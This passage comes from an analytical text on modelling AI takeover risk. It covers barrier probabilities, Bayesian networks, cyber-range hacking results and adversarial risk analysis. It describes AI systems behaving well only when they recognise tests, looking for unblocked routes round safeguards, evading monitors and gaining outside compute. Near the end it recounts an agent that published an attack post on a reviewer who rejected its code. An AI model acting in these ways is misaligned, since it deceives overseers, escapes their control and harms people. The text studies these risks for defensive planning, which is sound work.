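Destruction requires all four barriers to fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the probabilities of failure, each given that the earlier barriers have failed. If every barrier has a 50 per cent chance of holding, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent. A pessimist who gives each barrier 10 per cent gets 66 per cent, and an optimist who gives each 90 per cent gets 0.01 per cent. The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a difference in the chance of survival, which is only about three times higher for the optimist.

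They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 per cent. For the risk to be lower, someone who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a plateau would need to be more than 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight would succeed if there were no plateau.

In logic, this calculation has the same form as Carlsmith's. Both multiply the conditions that a catastrophe needs, and the failure of any one of Carlsmith's premises is also a way to survive. The difference lies in how many conditions there are and how the question sounds. Someone with no firm views might put 50 per cent on every item in any list, with these results:

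| What the list contains | Chance of catastrophe with 50% on each item |
|---|---|
| Six premises that must all be true for a catastrophe | 1.6% |
| Four barriers that must all fail for a catastrophe | 6.3% |
| Four tasks that people must all complete to survive | 93.8% |

The last row reverses the logic, because a single failure is fatal. An analyst has to justify the choice of gate before estimating any probabilities. If superintelligent AI is possible and nobody bans it, people might need to make every such system safe, and the last row would then be the better fit. The second row would fit better if a single barrier held everywhere.

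The published totals are also hard to compare because they refer to different events. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. They also count humanity as surviving if AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, so many takeovers would count as survival.

Cappelen and colleagues recognise that the barriers may not be independent, since some of the difficulties they raise apply to both alignment and oversight. For example, a system in conflict with people would be harder to align and harder to control. If alignment failed for this reason, oversight would be less likely to succeed. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), a commentary on their work, also warns about the limits of such "linear" models and examines how the layers relate to one another.

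One barrier can also weaken another by working well. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and a more powerful system defeats the technology in 2040. Without the technology, the loss of the city might have led to a ban that saved everyone else. The example shows that a safeguard's value can depend on how people respond to its success, though Cappelen and colleagues don't argue that people should allow accidents.

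Dung's *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* proposes using both approaches together. Dung treats the survival-story estimate as an upper bound on the risk, because the analyst may have overlooked ways to survive, and a traditional estimate like Carlsmith's as a lower bound, because the analyst may have overlooked ways to be destroyed. One way to survive that an analyst might overlook is that many misaligned systems could keep one another in check. Cappelen and colleagues class this as an extreme case of oversight, but Dung replies that classifying it does not help unless the analyst considered it when choosing the probability.

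If the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, at least one estimate would have to be wrong. But the two are true bounds only if the probabilities assigned to the listed stories are right. Someone who is too confident in alignment could produce an "upper bound" that is far too low.

### Bayesian networks and influence diagrams

A tree can represent a common cause if the analyst adds it explicitly. The usual tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each event to the factors that directly affect its probability. For the ten-step example, "general capability" would sit at the top with an arrow to each step. The analyst would need 21 numbers: one for the chance that capability is high, and two for each step, giving the chance of passing it with high and with low capability. Without this structure, the analyst would need 1,023 numbers to give the probability of every combination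 of success and failure across the ten steps.

The network also shows how evidence about one step affects the others. If a system fails the first step, the chance that it has high capability falls from 50 to 5 per cent, and the chance that it would pass the second falls from 50 to 9.5 per cent. Touzet and colleagues value the fact that anyone can inspect and dispute the arrows, but they warn that the arrows are strong assumptions and hard to validate.

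When analysts know that factors vary together but not why, they can use a copula, a mathematical function that combines the separate probabilities with a chosen pattern of dependence. But someone still has to choose the pattern, and few experts could say anything precise about even one pairwise correlation. Ten parameters have 45 of these correlations (10 × 9 / 2), and 20 parameters have 190.

Even all 45 correlations might not be enough to determine the answer. For example, suppose someone tosses two coins and places a third heads up only if the first two match. Every pair of coins is independent, yet the chance of three heads is 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 8. A network with a few well-chosen causes avoids some of this work, but Jackson and colleagues report that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them.

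An influence diagram is a Bayesian network that also includes decisions and the value of different outcomes. Researchers including Ben Cottier and David Manheim used this approach in the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which they began publishing in 2021. They mapped the main disagreements about AI risk and how they affect each other. For example, a view about how suddenly AI will improve affects both the chance that people get useful warnings and the chance that one developer or system gains a decisive lead. A list of premises could easily treat these as separate questions. The project's main product was the map, though its software could also accept probabilities.

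### The SaferAI method

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards usable numbers. The team, mainly from SaferAI, a French organisation that studies AI risk management, has tested its method most thoroughly on cyberattacks by people using AI. They divide these attacks into steps based on ATT&CK, start with the risk from attackers who do not use AI, and then estimate how much AI changes it.

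To connect their estimates to evidence, experts look at a task from a standard AI test and judge how likely attackers would be to pass a given step if that task were the hardest their AI could do. They answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. Each gives a best guess, a low value, a high value and a level of confidence. A Monte Carlo simulation then turns these ranges into a range of possible totals.

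The simulation takes all the values in each draw from a single expert, which preserves any correlation between experts' answers on different steps. Suppose one expert gives each of ten steps a probability of 0.95 and another gives each 0.05. Averaging their answers step by step and then multiplying gives 0.1 per cent. Multiplying each expert's answers and then averaging the two products gives 30 per cent. These figures match those in the ten-step example, but here the hidden factor is which expert is right.

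Murray and colleagues add a parent node to the network when several steps share a known cause, such as the attacker's skill. They also ask for the chance of passing each step given success at the earlier steps. But they leave out copulas for simplicity and don't model every dependence. For example, more people may attempt an attack that has become more likely to work. Suppose two cases are equally likely: 10 attempts with a 1 per cent chance of success each, or 90 attempts with a 9 per cent chance each. The expected number of successes is 4.1, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance gives only 2.5.

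Completing a model with this method can take experts up to a month of part-time work, because it may have tens of parameters, each with estimates for about five levels of AI capability. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried having a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its answers followed a trend similar to that of one of the two human groups. But five characters played by one language model probably share many of its errors, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

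The method is also meant to cover loss of control. That would be harder, because there is no record of such events happening without AI that could serve as a starting point. The experts would also have to judge how a misaligned system's success at one step affects its chances at the next, with almost no cases to learn from.

### Evidence from cyber ranges

Tests in which an AI must complete many steps in a row give some evidence about dependence between steps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, runs such tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the first version of the model succeeded in three of ten attempts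 and a later version in six of ten.

To complete a 32-step attack 30 per cent of the time, a model has to pass each step about 96.3 per cent of the time on average, given that it passed the earlier ones. Completing it 60 per cent of the time requires 98.4 per cent, so improving by two percentage points per step was enough to double the success rate.

Results on separate tasks can be a poor guide to success on a whole cyber range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model solved 71.4 per cent of narrow expert-level tasks and completed The Last Ones, a 32-step range, in two of ten attempts. If it had a 71.4 per cent chance of passing each step, independently of the others, it would have finished about once in 48,000 attempts. Dependence between the steps could explain part of the gap, but the steps may also be easier than the expert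 tasks, and a model can often retry a step within the same attempt.

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing run to an unrelated infrastructure fault.

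The test was demanding in some ways and lenient in others. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and the institute had not planted a way in. But the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

Twelve successes in a row would happen only about 5 per cent of the time if the true success rate were 78 per cent, so the rate on this network was probably higher. But all 12 runs used the same model on the same network under the same conditions, so they are not 12 independent tests of whether the model could break into a well-defended company. The setup error may also have helped in all of them.

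### A common cause or a single bottleneck

The jump from no successes to success in every completed run could have two explanations. The newer models might be better at every step because they are more capable in general. Or GPT-5.6 Sol might already have been able to do every step except one, which the newer models can do.

A made-up attack with ten steps shows why the overall results can't distinguish these explanations. In both cases below, the newer model passes every step 99 per cent of the time:

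| | General improvement | One bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Older model's chance at each step | 50% at all ten | 0.1% at the sixth, 99% at the others |
| Older model completes the attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Newer model completes the attack | 90% | 90% |
| Where the older model's runs end | Half at the first step, a quarter at the second | About 95% at the sixth step |
| Older model finishes if testers start it after the sixth step | 6% | 96% |

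The last two rows describe the data that would help most. Testers could record where each failed run ended, then start the older model just past where it usually got stuck. If it went on to finish, that point was the bottleneck. Because Zero Energy has no planted route, they would also need to check whether successful runs followed the same path. A model that found several paths may have avoided the obstacle without learning to overcome it. Repeating the test without the setup error would show whether the head start had also removed an obstacle.

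Results on separate challenges offer a partial answer, since a model that fails one can still attempt the next. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 such challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This favours a general improvement, though not decisively, because one new skill could have enabled the model to solve many of the extra challenges. A general improvement could also have got the model past a single bottleneck on Zero Energy.

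If the cause was general, analysts should not revise a takeover tree one leaf at a time. Evidence that a system can gain control of computing inside its developer (B) would also raise the probability that it can do so elsewhere (A), and perhaps that it can outlast people's response (C). If there was one bottleneck, a test of that skill would give a better warning than a general score. In either case, the Zero Energy result is weak evidence about C, because nobody was trying to stop the models.

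## Opponents that respond to the defence

If an attacker can see the defences before choosing a route, the probability of each attack depends on what the defender has done to prevent it.

Suppose two routes lead to the same goal. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.4 on route 1 and 0.2 on route 2. In the past, attackers took route 1 in 20 per cent of attempts and route 2 in 80 per cent. The defender can afford to halve the chance of success on one route. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is then:

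| Defence | Attackers choose routes as often as before | The attacker sees the defence and takes the better route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| Protect route 1 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Protect route 2 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

If the attacker takes each route with a fixed frequency, protecting route 2 is the better defence, because it reduces the overall chance of a successful attack to 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16. But an attacker who sees this defence will take route 1, so protecting route 2 achieves nothing. Protecting route 1 would have halved that attacker's chances, so it is the better defence against them, even though the estimates of how well each route works are the same.

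The old frequencies are still evidence of what attackers will do, because attackers may have had reasons to prefer route 2, such as lower cost, and some may stick to it. If a share s of attackers adapts, protecting route 2 leaves a risk of 0.16 + 0.24s, while protecting route 1 leaves a risk of 0.20 whatever they do. Protecting route 1 is therefore better if more than one attacker in six adapts.

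### A dispute over bioterrorism

Risk analysts in the United States argued about this problem for years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2006, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment of the risk that terrorists would use each of 28 pathogens. According to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, DHS took its method from studies of nuclear reactor safety. Five of the 17 stages in its event tree were chances for the authorities to stop or detect an attack, and terrorists determined the rest, for example by choosing a target. Experts supplied probabilities for every outcome, so DHS treated a terrorist's choice of target much as a reactor engineer treats a pump failure.

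At the department's request, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment. In its 2008 report, the council accepted that analysts can represent natural disasters as random, but called it "a fundamental problem" to represent terrorists' decisions only in this way. It argued that the probability of a terrorist choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input", meaning that analysts should work out what terrorists would choose from what they want, what they can do and what they can see of the defences.

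The reviewers also found mathematical errors and advised against using the assessment until DHS had corrected it. They objected that DHS had published only relative risks, scaled to add up to 1. With this scaling, a programme that halved the risk from every pathogen would leave the published figures unchanged.

Parnell, Borio and three other members of the review committee put the case more simply in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). They imagined experts using the same method before September 2001. The experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and aircraft as its weapon, and multiplying these would have made the attack look insignificant. This example is less convincing than the committee's main argument, because any plot described in enough detail is improbable in advance, and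 a sound analysis adds up the risk from all possible plots. The more serious problem is that the probabilities would have stayed the same however the United States changed its defences.

DHS promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later assessments, which left the department to decide which ones qualified.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Many US assessments used a simple formula:

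Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Risk can be calculated by multiplying threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs) and consequence (the harm a successful attack does). In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) objected that this formula ignores correlations among the three terms. For example, threat rises with vulnerability when terrorists look for weakly defended targets. Cox also objected that the formula cannot show how best to divide a budget, and recommended a two-level calculation instead. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence for which that response does the least harm. In the two-route example, this means comparing defences by the right-hand column of the table.

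Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the older approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They considered expected harm a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They also argued that every probability depends on what the person estimating it knows, whether it concerns an earthquake or a terrorist. Intelligence agencies learn about terrorists' intentions and capabilities by watching them, so the agencies' experts can use this knowledge in their estimates.

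Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an estimate can change what it is meant to predict. They imagined a defender who ranks five attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who learns the ranking. If the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, the middle attack becomes the most likely. An attacker who trusts the defender's judgement might instead attempt whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would predict the attack correctly.

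Vulnerability also depends on how patient the attacker is. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, the chance of success varies from day to day, and the attacker strikes only when that chance reaches a chosen threshold. If the daily chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an attacker with a threshold of 0.5 waits two days on average and succeeds 75 per cent of the time. One with a threshold of 0.9 waits ten days on average and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The defences are the same in both cases, so an analyst who gives the target a single vulnerability figure is implicitly assuming how patient the attacker is.

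### What the attacker can find out

Brown and Cox's main example concerns an attacker who investigates before choosing. Attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B has a 60 per cent chance, and a successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can concentrate on one attack, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or spread the budget over both, cutting each toll to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, and can attempt only one attack. On their figures, the expected number of deaths is:

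| What the attacker can learn before choosing | Defend against B only | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work (choosing A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the attacker can learn nothing, B is its obvious choice and the defender should concentrate on B. If the attacker can find out whether B would work, it will switch to A in the 40 per cent of cases where B would fail. Spreading the defence across A and B then becomes better, even though both sides began with the same probabilities. The defender therefore needs to know what an attacker could discover, as well as how likely each attack is to succeed.

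An attacker who can investigate both attacks makes fewer attempts but is more likely to succeed. On Brown and Cox's figures, before any defence, the chance of a successful attack is 72 per cent if the attacker can investigate both and 60 per cent if the attacker learns nothing. Brown and Cox nevertheless say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both, because an attacker who finds that neither would work will attempt nothing. That attacker only avoids attempts that would have failed, which is of little benefit to the defender.

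Their last example shows how past records can mislead. It uses invented data on two kinds of attack:

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as well as A for both groups, and looks weak in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against A, which may push elite attackers towards B, the attack that suits them best. An AI developer could make the same mistake with an incident log that combined old and new models. If weaker models had made most of the attempts on one route, that route would look safer than it was.

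### How far the criticism goes

In a letter to the journal, Ezell objected that toy examples do not show that the alternatives would work on real problems, and that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that a single counterexample refutes a general claim, and that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have.

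The two sides also disagreed about how well experts predict conflict. Brown and Cox cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research as showing that experts do slightly worse than random guessing. Ezell pointed to a US military forecasting project that aimed for 80 per cent accuracy. Brown and Cox replied with an evaluation of that project, which found that crude models could come close to the target by relying largely on past events. Such models missed every new outbreak of conflict. A forecast of "no AI takeover this year" has the same weakness, since it has been right every year so far but would be wrong in the year a takeover happened.

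Brown and Cox are right that a fixed probability of attack can point to the wrong defence, but that doesn't rule out putting probabilities on an opponent's choices. A defender who is unsure what an attacker can find out could assign a probability to each row of the table of expected deaths and calculate an average for each defence. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn.

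Later work supports this narrower criticism. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied several methods to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found that attackers' decisions are hard to judge directly, particularly because attackers adapt, and that modelling the attacker's choice helps divide that judgement into parts. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) still considered threat, vulnerability and consequence a "philosophically suitable" way to break risk down. It described risk as a function of the three, which does not require multiplying separate guesses.

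### Letting the attacker choose

An analyst can instead turn the event tree into a decision tree. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* recommends replacing each random event that represents a terrorist's decision with a node at which the terrorist chooses the most damaging option. The analyst works backwards from the end of the tree, averaging the outcomes at random events and taking the highest expected damage at the terrorist's decisions. The calculation then produces the probability of each attack.

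A second model adds the defender's moves before and after the attack. The defender chooses a defence d, the attacker sees it and chooses an attack a, and the defender responds with whatever measures m the earlier spending has made available. The defender's problem is:

min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

For example, a government can give people a vaccine after an attack only if it bought the vaccine beforehand. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, combined this sequence of moves with uncertainty about whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does. They demonstrated the model on a bioterrorism problem with made-up data, so the results don't estimate the actual risk.

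The last stage can change which defence is best. In the two-route example, suppose the defender could instead buy an emergency response that prevents 60 per cent of the harm from any successful attack. The attacker would still take route 1, but the expected harm would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the harm from a successful attack without that response, compared with 0.2 if the defender protected route 1.

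### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky has described a similar problem for AI, known as the nearest unblocked strategy. If developers forbid a harmful plan without changing the goal that led to it, the system is likely to choose the most similar plan that the prohibition doesn't cover. For instance, an AI built to maximise people's happiness might plan to give them a drug, and might switch to another if its developers banned the first.

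When an opponent responds to the defence, blocking one leaf of a tree raises the probability of another. In the four-leaf example, the top event, in which an AI holds computing that people cannot take back, had a probability of 0.00345. If the developer blocked leaf B, which covers its own computing, and nothing else changed, that probability would fall to 0.001, a reduction of 71 per cent. But if the system put the effort it would have spent on B into gaining outside computing, and so doubled the probability of A from 0.02 to 0.04, the probability of the top event would fall only to 0.002, a reduction of 42 per cent.

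The argument holds only if the system keeps its goal, can search for alternatives and has another route nearly as good as the first. Training may change the system's goal, because a system that learns not to deceive people in one way might become less inclined to deceive them in others. If it learned only to avoid the cases its developers had penalised, the argument would still hold. Developers can investigate which has happened by testing the system on kinds of misbehaviour that the training did not cover.

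The next-best route may also change with each new model. Jackson and colleagues point out that existing cybersecurity frameworks assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and cannot represent AI capabilities that change quickly. A route that an analyst dismissed as too difficult for one model could be the obvious alternative for its successor.

### Learning from failed attempts

An attacker can also learn by trying. The National Research Council recommended removing repeated attacks from the DHS tree, partly because it believed the first attack would change every assumption and value in the model. The earlier calculations of retries left this effect out because they treated attempts as independent.

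Suppose an AI system faces five routes and does not know which one is open. If it picks a route at random each time, without remembering which have failed, it has a 49 per cent chance of finding the open one within three attempts. If it never repeats a failed route, the chance is 60 per cent, and it is certain to succeed by the fifth attempt. If the developer changed the open route at random after each failure, remembering failed routes would not help, and the chance within three attempts would return to 49 per cent.

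A system that forgets everything when a task ends may still benefit from earlier failures. Copies of the system can leave records for one another, and further training can strengthen whatever behaviour earned a reward. Developers who penalise only the misbehaviour they detect may accidentally train the system towards misbehaviour they miss, even if it never plans to evade them.

The defender can learn from failures too, so the attacker gains only if it learns more from them than the defender does.

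### Tests that the system can influence

Analysts would like to base the probabilities in a takeover tree on tests of real systems, but an AI system might behave better because it is being watched. A pump may also perform differently in the laboratory than in the plant, but only because the conditions differ. Touzet and colleagues caution that observing a system in the laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about its behaviour elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

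Suppose a system would misbehave in a proportion x of real tasks, but recognises a proportion r of tests and always behaves well in those. The rate of misbehaviour that testers measure is

measured rate = (1 − r) × x

If a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the misbehaviour rate that testers measure will understate the true rate. When they observe misbehaviour in 1 per cent of tests, the true rate is 1 per cent if the system recognises none of the tests, 10 per cent if it recognises 90 per cent of them, and 100 per cent if it recognises 99 per cent. Running more tests would make the measured rate more precise but wouldn't show which of these is true. Testers could try to estimate separately the share of tests the system recognises, but that estimate would also depend on the system's behaviour.

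This affects some leaves more than others. People don't need to rely on a system to check whether it has permission to use a data centre. It is much harder to check independently whether the system pursues a goal its developers reject (M). Tests of capability fall in between, because a system that completes a difficult task has shown that it can, but one that fails may simply not have tried.

A test could also overstate the risk. A system that recognised an artificial scenario might misbehave because the scenario resembled fiction, yet act more responsibly in real work. Developers therefore cannot correct a test result by always assuming that the true risk is higher.

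If a developer gives more permissions to systems that behave well in tests, a misaligned system that passes will gain access it would not otherwise have had. A low estimate for M would then raise the probability of B. Brown and Cox give similar examples of estimates that change an attacker's behaviour, but in this case the attacker can also influence the estimate.

### Games and simulations

Game theory is a way to calculate what each side should do when its best choice depends on the other's. The two-route example is a simple game in which the attacker sees the defence first. If the attacker cannot see it, the defender may gain by being unpredictable. Suppose route 2 succeeds with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2. A defender who always protected route 1 would leave the attacker a 0.3 chance on route 2. A defender who chose at random, protecting route 1 five times in seven and route 2 otherwise,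 would reduce the attacker's best chance to 0.26, which would be the same on either route. An AI developer could similarly vary which agents' work its staff inspect.

These results depend on knowing the attacker's options and preferences. The calculation omits any route the analyst has not listed, and a system that cared more about avoiding discovery than about succeeding might not take the route with the highest chance of success. Standard game theory also assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. This is a strong assumption to make about a system whose developers do not know its goals.

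Adversarial risk analysis drops the assumption of common knowledge, as *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* explains. The defender assigns probabilities to what the opponent wants and believes, then uses them to work out how likely each action is. The defender still has to make judgements about the opponent, but about its reasons for acting instead of the action itself. Experts who disagree about what a misaligned system would do can at least find out whether they disagree about its goals or its knowledge.

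Another approach is agent-based modelling, in which the analyst writes rules for many simulated actors, such as AI agents, monitors and staff, and runs the simulation repeatedly. This suits situations with too many participants to solve as a game, and the actors don't have to behave optimally. But the results depend on the rules, and a simulated attacker can only combine moves that the analyst has given it.

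Red teaming, in which people play the attacker, can find moves that an analyst overlooked. The National Academies consider it a relatively inexpensive way for officials to learn what they have missed, but warn that it does not directly show how to divide money among defences. They also want red teams to immerse themselves in the enemy's culture and beliefs, which nobody can do with confidence for a misaligned AI. Another AI could play the attacker, but its developers would need some reason to believe it was using its full capabilities.

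### Planning for the worst case

A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can choose the defence with the least bad worst outcome. Brown and Cox recommend a version of this called robust optimisation, in which the defender considers every set of probabilities consistent with what is known. In their example, defending against both attacks limits expected deaths to 144,000 whatever the attacker can learn, while defending only against B could result in 342,000. But if the attacker has learned nothing, defending against both results in 60,000 more expected deaths.

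Worst-case planning requires less knowledge of the opponent's preferences than a game-theoretic model does. The National Academies observe that if the defender prepares for an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible, an attacker with any other aim will do no more damage than that. They acknowledge that this approach is very conservative but defend it as good management.

The method has had practical uses. An appendix to the same National Academies report describes laptop software that assesses the weak points of an electricity grid and the best way to defend it. But a grid has a known layout, and analysts can assume a limit on how many parts an attacker could destroy at once. If they assume no limit on what an AI can do, every defence looks equally useless. They must therefore assume some maximum capability, and their choice of defence may depend on that assumption. The guarantee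 also covers only the routes that they have listed.

### Defences that block many routes

Some defences work against several routes at once, as raising the cost of leaf C (outlasting people's response) did in the attack tree. For AI, such defences might include limits on every agent's permissions, or a reliable way to stop every copy of a system.

A general safeguard, which applies to every route, can be worth having even if it is weaker on each route than a targeted defence. In the original two-route example, suppose a general safeguard would cut the chance of success on every route by a third. An attacker who adapted would then take route 1, with a 0.27 chance of success. Protecting route 1 alone looks better, because it would leave the attacker a chance of only 0.2. But suppose the analyst missed a third route with a 0.3 chance of success. Protecting route 1 alone would then leave the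 attacker a 0.3 chance, while the general safeguard would still leave only 0.27.

This works only if the general safeguard covers the missing route, and the defender cannot check that in advance. An off switch that stopped every machine in the developer's data centres would not stop copies running elsewhere. Relying on one safeguard for every route also creates a common cause of failure, because a single flaw in it would open all of them.

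Brown and Cox would focus less on guessing where an attack will come and more on making essential systems resilient, so that they keep working or recover quickly whatever causes a disruption. For example, a hospital that can run without AI is better protected against both a hostile AI system and an ordinary software fault. Resilience is less useful against irreversible outcomes, so it can limit the damage before a takeover but may offer little protection after one.

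### Erratic systems

Much of this analysis assumes that the AI behaves strategically, but current systems often don't. The coding agent that deleted a live system at Amazon Web Services, for example, was doing a routine task badly. Some of the experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed doubted that rogue systems would behave strategically either.

Chance models are a reasonable way to analyse accidents in which agents damage live systems. If these accidents happen more often with one tool than with another, restricting the first tool will prevent more of them than restricting the second, because no opponent will deliberately switch tools. But an agent blocked by a safeguard may look for another way to finish its task, even without any hostile aim. An analyst should therefore check whether a restriction makes other kinds of accident more common before relying on past frequencies.

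A developer may also face both kinds of risk at once. In the two-route example, protecting route 1 was better if more than one attacker in six adapted. If a successful strategic system would do ten times as much harm as a successful erratic one, protecting route 1 would be better once more than about 2 per cent of attempts were strategic. A developer who relied only on past incidents could protect the wrong route, even if nearly all incidents were accidents.

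## Goals that cannot be specified in advance

Before modelling how a misaligned AI would respond to a defence, an analyst has to decide which outcome to put at the root of the tree and what the AI is trying to achieve. Both decisions are hard, because researchers disagree about which outcome would be the disaster and the usual methods for inferring an opponent's goals were designed for people.

### Choosing the top event

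Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for an estimate of its economic cost. They used these to define three grades:

| Grade | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, which is easy to contain | An AI agent buys something when its user only asked it to find the cheapest option |
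| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | An AI locks administrators out of critical systems until people take those systems offline |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, which nobody can ever reverse | Human extinction |

The boundary between the two lower grades is about $1.4 billion of damage, based on a US government threshold for a national-level event. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded. The other four were Strict, and all four ended in extinction.

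Analysts have more evidence for a less severe top event, such as an agent deviating from its instructions. Such deviations already happen, so analysts can study their causes, whereas human extinction has never happened. But an agent that buys the wrong thing may have misunderstood its instructions, and a tree of such errors might reveal little about how a capable system could take over.

Takeover doesn't fit neatly into these grades. Suppose an AI seized permanent control of every government but kept people alive and prosperous. This takeover would not be Bounded, because people could never undo it. Yet Stix and colleagues use economic damage to measure both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, so it could score lower than a long power cut. They acknowledge that economic damage may not be the perfect measure.

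ASI-PATH avoids this problem because Barrett and Baum do not count losing control as a catastrophe in itself, so their tree needs a branch for unsafe goals. With that branch, the illustrative figures for Bostrom's and Goertzel's views gave catastrophe probabilities of 0.51 and 0.1. If losing control counted as a catastrophe, only the containment figures would matter, and the probabilities would be 0.6 and 0.5. The fivefold disagreement would almost disappear without either expert changing his beliefs about AI. The advice would also change, because giving the AI good values would no longer reduce the calculated risk.

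A broader top event can also add causes. Stix and colleagues argue that people might lose control through malfunction alone, even if developers had solved the alignment problem. In the four-leaf example, an analyst who accepted this would put leaf M (the system pursues a goal its developers reject) under an OR gate with "the system malfunctions". Better training might then make M very unlikely but still leave much of the risk.

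### Inferring what an opponent wants

Security analysts often predict an opponent's next move from its motives. If a criminal gang encrypts a hospital's files, it will probably demand a ransom, so the hospital can prepare by keeping backups.

Bollinger and colleagues point out that this approach assumes readable goals. An AI with a badly specified objective might pursue it consistently and still seem baffling. They admit that their own method of detecting rogue AI from its behaviour could fail for the same reason, because nobody would monitor for effects that nobody had imagined an AI wanting.

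They suggest looking at who built and trained a system as well as the setting in which it works. This is only a partial guide, because a system's origins become harder to trace once it runs on computing it has acquired itself, and an analyst can know how developers trained a system without knowing what it learned to pursue.

### The coding agent that attacked a reviewer

Bollinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with an incident from February 2026. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small performance improvement to Matplotlib, a Python charting library. According to Willison (2026), the agent was responding to a request the project had labelled a "good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who reviews contributions, declined the change. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* attributes his decision to a policy requiring human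 contributions.

The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping". The agent later published an apology.

Shambaugh investigated the incident in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

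The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, though one clause of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", apparently with a "not" missing. The denial is hard to check because the only activity records are from GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and the operator could have sent the agent private messages.

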